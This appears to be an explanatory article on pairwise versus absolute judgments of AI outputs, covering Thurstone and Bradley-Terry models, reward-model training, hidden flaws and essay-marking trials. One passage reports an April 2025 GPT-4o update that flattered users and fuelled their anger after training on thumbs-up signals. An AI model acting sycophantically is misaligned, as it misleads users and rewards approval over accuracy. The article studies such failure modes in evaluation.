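# Pairwise and absolute judgments of AI outputs whose flaws are hard to see

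## Two ways to ask for a judgment, and three ways a flaw can be hard to see

Developers of AI systems depend on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to judge their systems' answers. They can ask for a judgment in two basic ways. In a pairwise judgment, the judge sees two answers together and chooses the better one. In an absolute judgment, the judge scores or grades a single answer on a fixed scale. Both methods are much older than AI, and psychologists, food scientists and exam boards have long used them. The choice between them matters most when the better answer is hard to identify because the answers are nearly equal in quality or because one has a flaw that most judges overlook.

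Suppose a user asks an AI system for code that counts the days between two dates. Answer A is correct, but it is a few terse lines with no commentary. Answer B has helpful comments, a friendly explanation and worked examples, but it treats every fourth year as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they divide by 400, so 1900 and 2100 have no 29 February. B gives the right count for any two dates from March 1900 to February 2100, so a judge who tests it on this year's dates will find nothing wrong. But it would miscount the length of a 99-year lease signed in 2026 by one day.

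An absolute judgment of these answers might use a five-point scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Assessors often also supply a rubric, a written list of criteria and levels that British exam boards call a mark scheme. For a pairwise judgment, the judge only has to pick A or B. Some interfaces also have the judge rate how strongly they prefer the winner, or allow a tie.

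Developers use a large set of these judgments to train a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single number. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The system under training then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, without anyone needing to look at the new answers. If judges chose B for its comments and examples, training will produce more comments and examples, and nothing in the data will count against the leap-year error. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Ratings can also feed into training directly, as when users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply.

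### From Thurstone to the classroom

The theory of pairwise judgment goes back to Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, who started from the fact that a person who compares the same two objects twice does not always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that an object makes a slightly different impression on each occasion, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. An object that is much better than another nearly always wins, but the closer the two are in quality, the more their impressions overlap and the more evenly the judgments split. The split can therefore serve as a measure of the distance between them. In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that impressions vary equally for every object, an essay that wins 76% of its comparisons with another lies about one standard deviation above it.

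Earlier laboratory work mostly studied qualities like weight and brightness, which instruments can measure. Thurstone's method needed no physically measurable quantity, and the paper's examples include handwriting and English composition. Thurstone was more cautious about pooling the judgments of many people. For compositions, he called the step from one observer to a group "not so certain", and he considered it safe only if the group had not split over particular elements of the work.

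The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed a very similar model in 1952. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) traces the work to sensory testing of food, which has no natural measuring scale and in which tasters tire quickly, so it helps to give them only two samples at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 to rate chess players. In practice, the Bradley-Terry model gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's.

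British exam boards took up paired comparison in the 1990s to check whether their grades were worth the same. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes the earlier procedure, in which examiners kept their own board's standard in mind and decided whether another board's scripts fell above, at or below it. The outcome depended on each examiner's severity, which is how much lower or higher they tended to judge all scripts than their colleagues did. In the new procedure, about ten to twenty examiners, usually at a two-day meeting, repeatedly compared pairs of scripts. An examiner's severity shifts their judgment of both scripts in a pair equally, so it does not affect which one wins.

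Alastair Pollitt, the main advocate of these studies, went on to propose replacing conventional marking with comparisons altogether, an idea Cambridge Assessment calls "far more radical". Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, dates marking to little more than two centuries ago, when universities needed a way to cope with growing numbers of graduates. The alternative is called comparative judgement (CJ). Several judges each make many pairwise judgments, and a statistical model turns the results into a scale of quality. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Compare the marking* credits Pollitt, along with the campaigning of Daisy Christodoulou and David Didau, with bringing CJ to a wider audience in education. It remains a minority practice, and AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, a lay introduction from an English exam board, asks why a method almost a century old is not more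 widely used. The case for CJ rests on the idea that people compare more accurately than they score, and essay-marking trials have since tested this.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a quality value, q. The probability that a judge prefers item A to item B depends only on the difference between their values:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that one item beats another. With a difference of zero, the formula gives 50%, a coin toss. Larger differences give these results:

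| qA − qB, in logits | Odds that A beats B | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | about 55% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 | about 60% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | about 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | about 88% |

To build a scale, an analyst uses the formula to find the quality values that make the observed wins and losses most probable. This doesn't require comparing every pair, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons when there are hundreds of items. If A is 2 logits above some item C, and B is 1.6 logits above C, then A is 0.4 logits above B, and the model predicts that A would win about 60% of their comparisons.

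Two properties of the formula matter for flawed answers. First, the scale has no natural zero. Adding ten to every quality value leaves all the probabilities the same, so the values show how answers compare with each other but not whether any of them is good. Second, the model places all items on a single line, as though every judge were looking for the same thing. Bradley found that this usually worked well for food and consumer products. Where it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the choice whenever that item appeared. A bug that only some judges notice is such a characteristic.

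### Agreement without accuracy

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from noise, such as lapses of attention. At a reliability of 0.8, one fifth of the variation is noise. CJ studies usually report a version of this figure, the scale separation reliability (SSR), which runs from 0 to 1. Validity is the degree to which the scores reflect the quality the assessor set out to measure.

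Pooling judgments can hide disagreement between judges, as a small example in Bradley and Terry's original paper shows. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each taster judged every pair of diets five times. The tasters had clear but different preferences. The first taster chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven of ten. When their judgments are pooled, the three diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins, which makes the meats look similar in quality.

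Agreement among judges can also mislead. Suppose twenty programmers judge the two date functions, each trying a few dates from recent years, and eighteen prefer B. Odds of nine to one put B about 2.2 logits above A, and a second group of twenty programmers testing the same way would probably produce a similar figure. Asking for scores would not help, since these programmers would give B mostly fives and A mostly fours. Researchers can't observe the "real differences" in the definition of reliability, so they estimate them from the consistency of the judgments, and anything that sways judges consistently is counted as a real difference. The programmers' judgments are therefore highly reliable but have no validity as a measure of whether the code works.

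According to Bramley, a comparison exercise is valid only if the judges share, to some extent, a conception of what makes one script better than another, and if the features that influence them are the ones the assessment's designers cared about. The twenty programmers meet the first condition but not the second. Analysts can check individual judges with a misfit statistic, which rises when a judge often prefers items that the others placed low. Bramley reasonably reads a high value as a sign that the judge has a different idea of quality. But if only one programmer routinely tested century years, that programmer would also show high misfit, and an analyst who removed the misfitting judges would remove the only one who had found the bug.

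Something similar happened to a commercial product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials collected both absolute judgments (thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks) and pairwise ones (side-by-side preferences). Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. The company's early assessment was that a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably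 contributed, in combination with other changes.

### Three cases

Judges can struggle to rank two answers for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one difficulty may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, the judges understand both answers fully, but the answers are very close in quality. Suppose both date functions follow the real calendar and A's variable names are slightly clearer. The pair is a near-tie, meaning that the quality gap (the true difference in quality) is small compared with the noise in the judgments. With a gap of 0.2 logits, 45 judgments in 100 will go to the slightly worse answer. These errors are mostly random, so more judgments help to cancel them, and a wrong choice does little harm because the answers are almost equally good. For differences this small, Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, thought it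 reasonable to simplify the judge's task and ask only for a ranking, since a scoring scale could suggest precision that the judgments did not have.

In the original pair, by contrast, the true gap is large, but most judges never see it because the leap-year error is hidden. The probability that a judge notices a given flaw is called the detection rate. Researchers can estimate it with planted flaws, which are known errors that they insert into an output. Judges who miss the flaw still have to choose, so they rely on what they can see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from 2026, warns that "a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong". This is one form of polish bias, the tendency to prefer the more fluent, longer or more confident answer when the judge hasn't noticed a flaw. It pushes every judge who misses the error towards B, so extra judges of the same kind only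 repeat the mistake.

The vote count alone may not show which of these two situations a developer faces. Suppose one judge in five finds the error and always chooses A, while the other four go by presentation and choose A 44% of the time. A's share of the vote is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.44, or about 55%, the same as in a near-tie with a gap of 0.2 logits. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the split group's votes would therefore give a trivial difference between a function that works and one that does not. Thurstone's caution about pooling concerned this kind of split group.

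Both answers can also share the flaw. If A, too, treated every fourth year as a leap year, the error would lower both quality values by the same amount, and the difference between them, which is all that a comparison measures, would not change. Even a judge who knew about the year 2100 could not report the problem by choosing A or B. In an absolute judgment, that judge could give both answers a 1, although a judge who missed the error would still give both high marks. Shared flaws are probably common in practice. Developers often take both answers from the model they are training, or from a close relative, because such data suits the training better, and a model that gets the calendar wrong in one answer may well repeat the error in the other. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only the better of those available, that sometimes all of them are wrong, and that a model can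 still learn from such pairs. It can learn from whatever differs between the two answers, such as clearer wording, but it cannot learn from the comparison that the calendar rule is wrong unless someone includes a correct answer.

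## Choosing the question: what a comparison removes and what it gives up

Scores can also rank two answers, if the developer subtracts one from the other. Whether this is more accurate than asking for a choice depends on what goes wrong when people give scores. A simple model splits every score into three parts:

score = quality + severity + error

A judge's severity is the same in every score the judge gives. Here it is positive for a lenient judge and negative for a strict one. Error covers everything that changes from one score to the next.

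### When severity cancels out

Suppose answer A is truly 0.3 points better than answer B on a five-point scale. Severity varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.6. If different judges score A and B, the difference between their scores contains the true gap, two severities and two errors. The variances of independent sources add, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.6²), or about 1.41 points. The true gap is about a fifth of that. If the noise follows a bell curve, A gets the higher score only about 58% of the time.

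If one judge scores both answers, the judge's severity affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only the two errors remain, with a combined standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85 points, and A gets the higher score about 64% of the time. To do as well with separate judges, the developer would have to average scores from about three judges for each answer.

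A harsh judge can put two scripts in the right order by scoring both, because the harshness cancels when the scores are compared. *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, counts this cancellation as a principal advantage of paired comparison. It is a reason to give both answers to the same judge, but does not by itself favour asking for a choice. The two are easy to confuse in exam marking. Usually only one or two people mark each script, so a board that switches to comparison changes both the question and which scripts each judge sees. An AI developer can separate these changes by sending both answers to one judge and asking for two scores.

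Asking a judge to choose between two answers helps with ties. A judge who scores in whole numbers will often give the same score to two answers that are 0.3 points apart. The developer then has no preference to record, even if the judge would have picked one if asked.

Neither method cancels an error that affects only one answer, such as overlooking the leap-year mistake in B.

### Thurstone's law with shared errors

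Severity is one of several influences that can affect both items in a pair. Thurstone's general law allows for all of them through a correlation term. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, another of Thurstone's papers, gives it as:

S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the quality values of the two items, and σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the judge's impressions of them. The correlation r, between −1 and 1, measures how much the two impressions in a single judgment rise and fall together. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. x12 is the share of comparisons that item 1 wins, converted into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

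When r is positive, the square root shrinks and the better item wins more often. Thurstone's example was a judge in a generous mood, who sees a little more merit than usual in both handwriting samples. A judge's severity also shifts both scores together. In the example above, each score has a variance of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, of which 0.64 comes from severity. So r is 0.64 when one judge handles both answers and zero when two judges do, and the law gives the same 64% and 58%. Moods also change, so comparing both answers at once will cancel more of the shared error than having one judge score them on different days.

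The correlation can also be negative. An unusually good sample may make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, which Thurstone called a contrast effect. The errors in the two impressions then go in opposite directions, which makes the difference between the impressions noisier. With an r of −0.3, A would win only about 57% of the time, slightly less than with two separate judges. Thurstone expected contrast to be weak for complex things like handwriting, and for items close in quality, and thought it fairly safe to set r to zero in those cases.

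CJ rests on the simplest version of the law, which also assumes that r is zero. This assumption can distort distances. If r were really 0.64, an analyst who assumed zero would read A's 64% of wins as a gap of 0.5 points when the true gap is 0.3, though A would still come out ahead. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling".

### Whether people judge badly in isolation

Advocates of CJ often make a stronger claim, that even a single judge is more accurate when comparing than when scoring. They usually cite the psychologist Donald Laming. His *Relativity in Human Judgment* (2025) restates a long-held view that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". On this view, someone who scores an answer on its own is still comparing it with something, such as the answer before it.

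The evidence comes mainly from experiments on absolute identification. Participants learn a number for each item in a set that varies in one quality, such as the pitch of a tone, and then have to give the right number when an item appears alone. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed the early results. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options, and listeners conveyed at most about 2.5 bits per judgment however many tones they heard. That is equivalent to identifying six pitches without error. Across the simple qualities that Miller surveyed, including loudness, saltiness and size, the average was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. Yet Laming estimates that people can detect about 2,000 separate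 steps over the same range of pitch when they hear tones in pairs.

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) notes that spacing items further apart barely helps people identify them. Two neighbouring items that people tell apart almost perfectly on their own become easy to confuse within a larger set. Responses also lean towards the item that came just before, and away from earlier ones. The paper explains these results with a model in which people judge how the current item differs from the previous one, then use that difference and the previous correct answer to work out a response. In this model, people keep no lasting memory of absolute levels.

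If the same thing happens with AI answers, an answer's score will depend partly on the answer the judge read just before it. Laming raises this worry about exam marking, where everyone assumes the order of scripts makes no difference. Nobody can check this assumption directly on real scripts, because their true marks are unknown. Laming accepts that results for tones may not carry over to scripts.

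There are good reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI outputs. A five-point scale falls within the limit of six or seven categories, and Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point scales because finer ones seemed to add little. The limit matters more for marks out of 100, and for near-ties, since two nearly equal answers will usually fall into the same category. It also applies only to items that differ in a single quality. People can recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many. Participants could distinguish about 10 positions (3.25 bits) for a point on a line, but about 24 (4.6 bits) for a dot in a square. AI answers also differ in many ways, but a judge who scores them must still reduce those differences to one number.

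Psychologists also disagree about whether absolute identification is relative at all. In *Is absolute identification always relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) found that people became more accurate after a large jump between items. They objected that the model could predict this only by making its other predictions worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model did predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimated the size. Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the idea more directly in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* by asking people to report the size of the step from the previous line to the current one. In the model, people always do this, but the participants did it poorly. When people instead matched a line against eight others on the screen, their errors were much more like those in absolute identification.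 Guest and colleagues concluded that people probably compare each item with examples in long-term memory.

On either account, the judge needs something to compare the item with. In a pairwise judgment, every judge sees the same second item on the screen, while a judge giving a score has to rely on memory. How much this matters probably depends on the judge's recent experience. Laming describes experiments from 1928 in which Wever and Zener had people judge weights with and without lifting a standard weight first. Leaving out the standard halved the number of lifts and did not reduce precision, apparently because people compared each weight with the preceding ones instead. By analogy, a judge who scores a long run of similar answers may lose little by not having a second answer alongside, but a judge who sees only one answer may lose much more.

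Research on people's ratings of each other points the same way. In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson looked at studies of job performance, attitudes and personality traits, and found that ratings were more valid when the question explicitly asked for a comparison with other people. But these were still ratings, so the result supports telling raters what to compare against more than replacing scores with choices.

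Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that CJ papers describing the superiority of comparison as well established rarely cite anyone except Thurstone and Laming, and rarely assess that work critically. CJ researchers usually leave out that Laming went on to write that "these judgments are little better than ordinal", meaning that they give an order and hardly anything more. Laming thought people were poor at both kinds of judgment, and wanted exams to use only questions that could be marked objectively.

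Kelly and colleagues also doubt that Thurstone's work applies to essays. Thurstone used items that people can take in almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting samples. A judge comparing two long scripts has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on an internal standard, as Bramley had already suggested. Comparing two long AI answers presents the same difficulty. Pollitt defended CJ by arguing that it works in practice whether or not Thurstone's assumptions hold. Kelly and colleagues reply that advocates cannot both justify the method by its psychology and treat the details of that psychology as irrelevant. They argue only that CJ's supporters have not assembled the evidence, not that the method is fundamentally flawed. This seems fair, since the laboratory work makes an advantage for comparison plausible but provides little evidence of how large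 it is for any particular kind of answer.

### Measuring the noise in each format

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the advantage on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly gave each worker one of two versions. In the scoring version, workers answered each question with a number. In the comparison version, they saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. Four tasks tested perception or knowledge: how much of a box a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities and the frequencies of piano notes. In the other three, workers counted spelling mistakes in paragraphs, judged advertising taglines, or judged how relevant images were to the search term "Internet".

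To put the two versions on the same footing, the researchers turned the scores into choices by checking which of a worker's consecutive answers was larger, with a tie counting as half an error. Both numbers came from the same worker, so severity cancelled in the scoring version too. Any remaining advantage for comparison must therefore have another source. (Researchers in essay marking have also built pseudo-comparisons out of ordinary marks.)

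Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures for the seven tasks:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
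| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Image relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparison had the lower figure in six of the seven tasks. Its advantage was largest for circles and piano notes, which resemble the stimuli used in psychology laboratories. The two formats were within two percentage points of each other on spelling and taglines, which were the two tasks that involved reading and are the most like judging AI text. The 2014 figures favored comparison more. They put the error for scoring city distances at 46%, compared with 20% in the revision, and showed comparison slightly ahead on taglines.

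Scoring took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing. But these times are for a whole task, and the two versions required different numbers of responses, so the times do not show how much faster one comparison is than one score.

A lower error rate does not by itself make comparisons the better choice, because a comparison also carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues analyzed this tradeoff. Suppose d items share n judgments equally. With scoring, each item gets n/d scores, and their average has an expected squared error of σc² × d/n, where σc is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. For comparisons with noise σo, they used Thurstone's model and proved that, with enough judgments, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve lies between two fixed multiples of σo² × d/n.

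Both results contain the factor d/n, so doubling the number of judgments halves the error of either format. Which format is better therefore depends on the ratio of the two noise levels and on how widely the items range in quality, not on the number of judgments or items. However, the theorem does not give a usable threshold. With the constants in the 2014 paper, comparison is certain to be better only if a score is at least nine times as noisy as a comparison, and scoring is certain to be better only if a score has less than about a seventieth of a comparison's noise. The 2015 paper left the exact boundary for future work.

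For a single near-tie, it is easier to find the point at which comparison becomes better than scoring. Suppose many judges see both answers A and B. The developer can average the differences between their scores, or ask each judge to choose the better answer and count the votes. If choices and scores each favored the better answer 64% of the time, the vote would need about 50% more judges to be as dependable as the average, because it ignores the size of each difference. If choices were instead right about 67% of the time, the vote would be as dependable with the same number of judges. A gain in accuracy of about three percentage points therefore makes up for the information that comparison loses, and the gain needed is slightly smaller if scores must be whole numbers.

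Shah and colleagues also tested the formats with small panels. They drew five workers at random from each version, estimated the items' values from their responses and measured the error against the truth, repeating this 100 times. Comparison had about half the squared error of scoring for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, where the formats had been almost equally noisy, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 against 0.350). In all three tasks, comparison was better at recovering the order of the items, which is usually what a developer wants from a pair of answers.

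They advise trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known before collecting the rest. An AI developer could take pairs in which one answer is known to be better, have some judges choose the better answer and others score both, and see which group gets the order right more often. The trial should use the same kind of answers as the main collection, since the advantage varied so much between tasks. It should also include hidden flaws if the main collection is likely to contain them, because the theorem assumes that judges' errors are spread evenly around the true quality, and judges who overlook the same flaw err in the same direction.

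### What a choice leaves out

A judge who would give A a 5 and B a 4 makes the same choice as one who would give A a 5 and B a 1, so the choice doesn't record the size of the gap. Across many judgments, the Bradley–Terry model can recover some of that information from A's share of the wins, but only because judges sometimes disagree. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, the gap could be large or enormous. Shah and colleagues proved that the worst-case error grows without limit unless the analyst can assume some maximum distance between the items. Comparisons therefore measure small gaps best, though these matter least. The share of wins also reflects how many judges prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. When only a few judges have noticed a serious flaw, ignoring how strongly they object can reverse the verdict.

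CJ also usually has no rubric, so the judges decide which criteria to use. Kelly and colleagues cite a study by McMahon and Jones in which students and teachers compared accounts of a chemistry experiment. The students favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation, yet both groups produced reliable scales, with reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.87. Without written criteria, it is also hard to explain to a student why a script received its grade. Pollitt answered that the record of every comparison provides an audit trail, and that a disputed script can be sent out for more judgments. Kelly and colleagues object that more comparisons do not show that the judges used appropriate criteria. A developer can avoid much of this loss by giving judges written criteria and asking them to explain their choices.

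Even with such an instruction, a choice between two answers can't show whether either is acceptable, because a comparison removes the overall level of quality along with the judge's severity. A developer deciding whether a system is good enough to release needs to know that level, and so has to use absolute scores, which also reflect severity. In the earlier example, severity and error together give a single score a standard deviation of 1 point. If the pass mark is 4, about one judge in six would pass an answer whose true quality is 3.

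## What essay-marking trials found when comparison was set against rubric scoring

Essay marking offers the most direct evidence on how the two methods compare in practice, because researchers have tried both on the same or closely matched essays. Nobody knows an essay's true quality, so researchers cannot count errors as Shah and colleagues did with city distances. Instead, they measure agreement with the principal examiner, who sets the marking standard for an exam paper, and predictive value, which is the correlation between students' scores on an essay and their results in a related assessment. A correlation of 1 means that both put the students in exactly the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Students perform unevenly from one task to the next, so no method can reach a predictive value of 1, but a method with less noise should come closer. Neither measure would reveal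 a fault that examiners in general overlook, so the trials are evidence about noise in judgments, not about hidden flaws.

### A regulator's trial with history answers

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, published its trial in November 2018 as *Rank ordering versus marking*, by Holmes, Black and Morin. The trial used 60 answers to each of three history questions from AS exams, which students usually sit at 17. Each question asked students to analyse historical sources and was among the least consistently marked on its paper.

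Six to eight experienced examiners had already marked the answers to each question with the ordinary mark scheme. A group of 12 to 15 examiners per question then used two comparative methods. In rank ordering, each examiner sorted all 60 answers on paper, starting from six or seven anchor answers that the principal examiner had picked to illustrate different levels of quality. In paired comparison, each examiner judged 60 random pairs on a screen. For both methods, the examiners replaced the mark scheme with a diagram of the qualities of a good historical answer, which they had a day's training in using.

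The order implied by an examiner's marks had an average correlation of 0.57 with the principal examiner's order, compared with 0.59 for rank ordering, a difference well within chance. Examiners also agreed with one another about equally under both methods (0.53 for marking and 0.52 for ranking). Most of the people doing the ranking had never marked these papers, which may have put rank ordering at a slight disadvantage.

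Paired comparison pools everyone's choices into one scale, so it doesn't produce a separate ranking for each examiner. Holmes and colleagues therefore compared all three methods by how well they predicted students' marks on the other paper of the same qualification. With every judgment included, the methods' average predictive values over the three questions were almost identical, between 0.56 and 0.58. Marking did best on one question (0.61, against 0.53 for comparison) and worst on another (0.45, against 0.50).

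The comparisons for one question had taken about 60 hours, so the researchers tested whether fewer would have been enough. They drew random subsets of that question's 705 comparisons, refitted the model and checked its predictive value, repeating this 100 times for each subset size. About 130 comparisons, with each answer appearing in roughly four, predicted as well as one examiner's marks. About 155 comparisons, with each answer appearing in about five, predicted as well as the average of two examiners' marks. Each comparison took about five minutes and covered two answers, so comparing each answer five times took about 12.5 minutes per answer. The researchers estimated that double marking takes up to 30 minutes.

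Wheadon (2018), in *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!*, presented these figures the next day as the trial's key finding. His company, No More Marking, runs the comparison website that the trial used. More caution is warranted because nobody timed the marking. The researchers assumed that it took about as long as rank ordering, for which examiners reported anything from 4 to 40 hours. The savings also depend on using close to the fewest comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model can handle. The model starts to break down below about 150, and an exam board would have to identify that limit in advance. Holmes and colleagues would add a safety margin, which would reduce the saving. With all the data included, comparison reached 0.66 on this question and marking 0.62, so the lead did not keep growing with more judgments as Wheadon had suggested it would.

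### Comparisons made out of ordinary marks

When comparison does better than a single mark, it may be because people judge more accurately with two essays in front of them, as its advocates believe, or because several people judge each essay, which would improve ordinary marking too. Benton and Gallacher (2018) found a way to separate these explanations in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*

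The study used 150 essays of about 500 words from a 2014 GCSE English Language exam, which students in England take at about 16. For one earlier study, 17 examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40. For another, 16 different examiners had compared the same essays in random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 pairs.

The researchers then rebuilt the comparison data using only the marks. They matched each judge with a marker, who was a different person, and used that marker's marks to decide the judge's comparisons. For example, if judge 10 had compared scripts 108 and 20, the script that marker 10 had given the higher mark won. If the marks were equal, the researchers chose the winner at random. Finally, they turned the artificial wins and losses into a scale, as they would for a real comparative judgement exercise.

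The real and artificial data therefore had the same pairs, the same number of judgments per essay and the same kind of analysis. They differed in whether someone had viewed the two essays together and picked one, or had marked each essay separately. The researchers measured predictive value against the students' results in supervised English Language coursework (128 students) and in the whole English Literature GCSE (121 students).

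| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with Language coursework | Correlation with Literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Comparison, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.512 | 0.578 |
| Artificial comparisons from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, scaled | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
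| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Average of two marks, scaled | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |
| Principal examiner's mark | 1 | unknown | 0.608 | 0.692 |

(In adaptive pairing, software uses the results so far to match essays of similar quality.)

If seeing two essays together improved people's decisions, the real comparisons should have predicted better than the artificial ones. Their correlation was 0.01 higher on one measure and 0.04 lower on the other, even though the comparison judges had marked this exam paper before and the 17 markers had not. Each correlation was based on fewer than 130 students, so differences this small could be due to chance. The result is evidence against a large benefit from viewing essays side by side, but it does not rule out a small one.

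CJ's advantage over a single mark must therefore come mostly from the two things it shared with the artificial comparisons, the number of judgments and the statistics. The rows for scaled marks show the effect of statistics alone. The researchers scaled the marks by subtracting each examiner's average and dividing by that examiner's standard deviation, which removes differences in severity and in how widely examiners spread their marks. Scaling closed between a third and a half of the gap between one mark and random-pair comparison, and adding a second marker closed the rest.

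In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones reanalysed published CJ studies using raw scores instead of modelled ones. This reduced reliability and validity in about a fifth of cases. Comparison needs a model less than rubric scoring does, because a judge's severity cancels out within each pair. Jones's result suggests that CJ's success usually depends more on the number of judgments than on the model.

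In the table, the average of 17 marks predicted far better than the artificial comparisons, although these drew on about 13 marks per essay. Turning marks into wins and losses discarded the size of every difference, which removed roughly half of the predictive gain from the extra markers. Real comparisons took 3.5 minutes per pair, while Benton and Gallacher estimated from a questionnaire that marking one essay took about 7 minutes, or 14 for two. Real comparisons therefore predicted as well as artificial ones in a quarter of the time. Even so, a full CJ exercise took slightly longer than triple marking would have, and it predicted only about as well as double marking.

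### Three quick scores against ten comparisons

If comparison's real strength is speed, a faster way of scoring might match it. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested one called levels-only marking. A detailed mark scheme for essays usually describes several levels of quality and gives each level a range of marks. Examiners find it slow and difficult to decide where in the range an essay belongs. In levels-only marking, they skip that step and choose only a level, from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. The two add up to a score out of 10.

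The trial used 450 handwritten GCSE English essays from 2019, in three sets of 150 with the same distribution of original marks. Each new method had its own set, so that no examiner worked faster from having already read an essay. Fifteen experienced examiners compared essays in pairs and ranked them in packs of ten, and ten of them also did levels-only marking. Depending on the method, each essay appeared in about 20 pairs, appeared in eight packs, or received five levels-only scores. The researchers removed one examiner's comparisons and rankings because they fitted poorly with everyone else's. The detailed marks came from the original exam, where one examiner marked each essay, as did an estimate of how long that marking took. The researchers measured each method's predictive value by correlating its results with the students' marks for a similar essay in another exam paper.

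Examiners took 8.9 minutes to give a detailed mark, 3.1 minutes to give a levels-only score, 3.7 minutes to compare a pair and 30.6 minutes to rank a pack. Some sets of essays were easier to predict from than others, so the last column below gives the predictive value of the original detailed marks for the same set.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Predictive value | Detailed marks, same essays |
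|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marking | 1 | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 | – |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Comparison | 6 | 183 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Comparison | 18.7 | 568 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Rank ordering | 3 packs | 153 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 packs | 381 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

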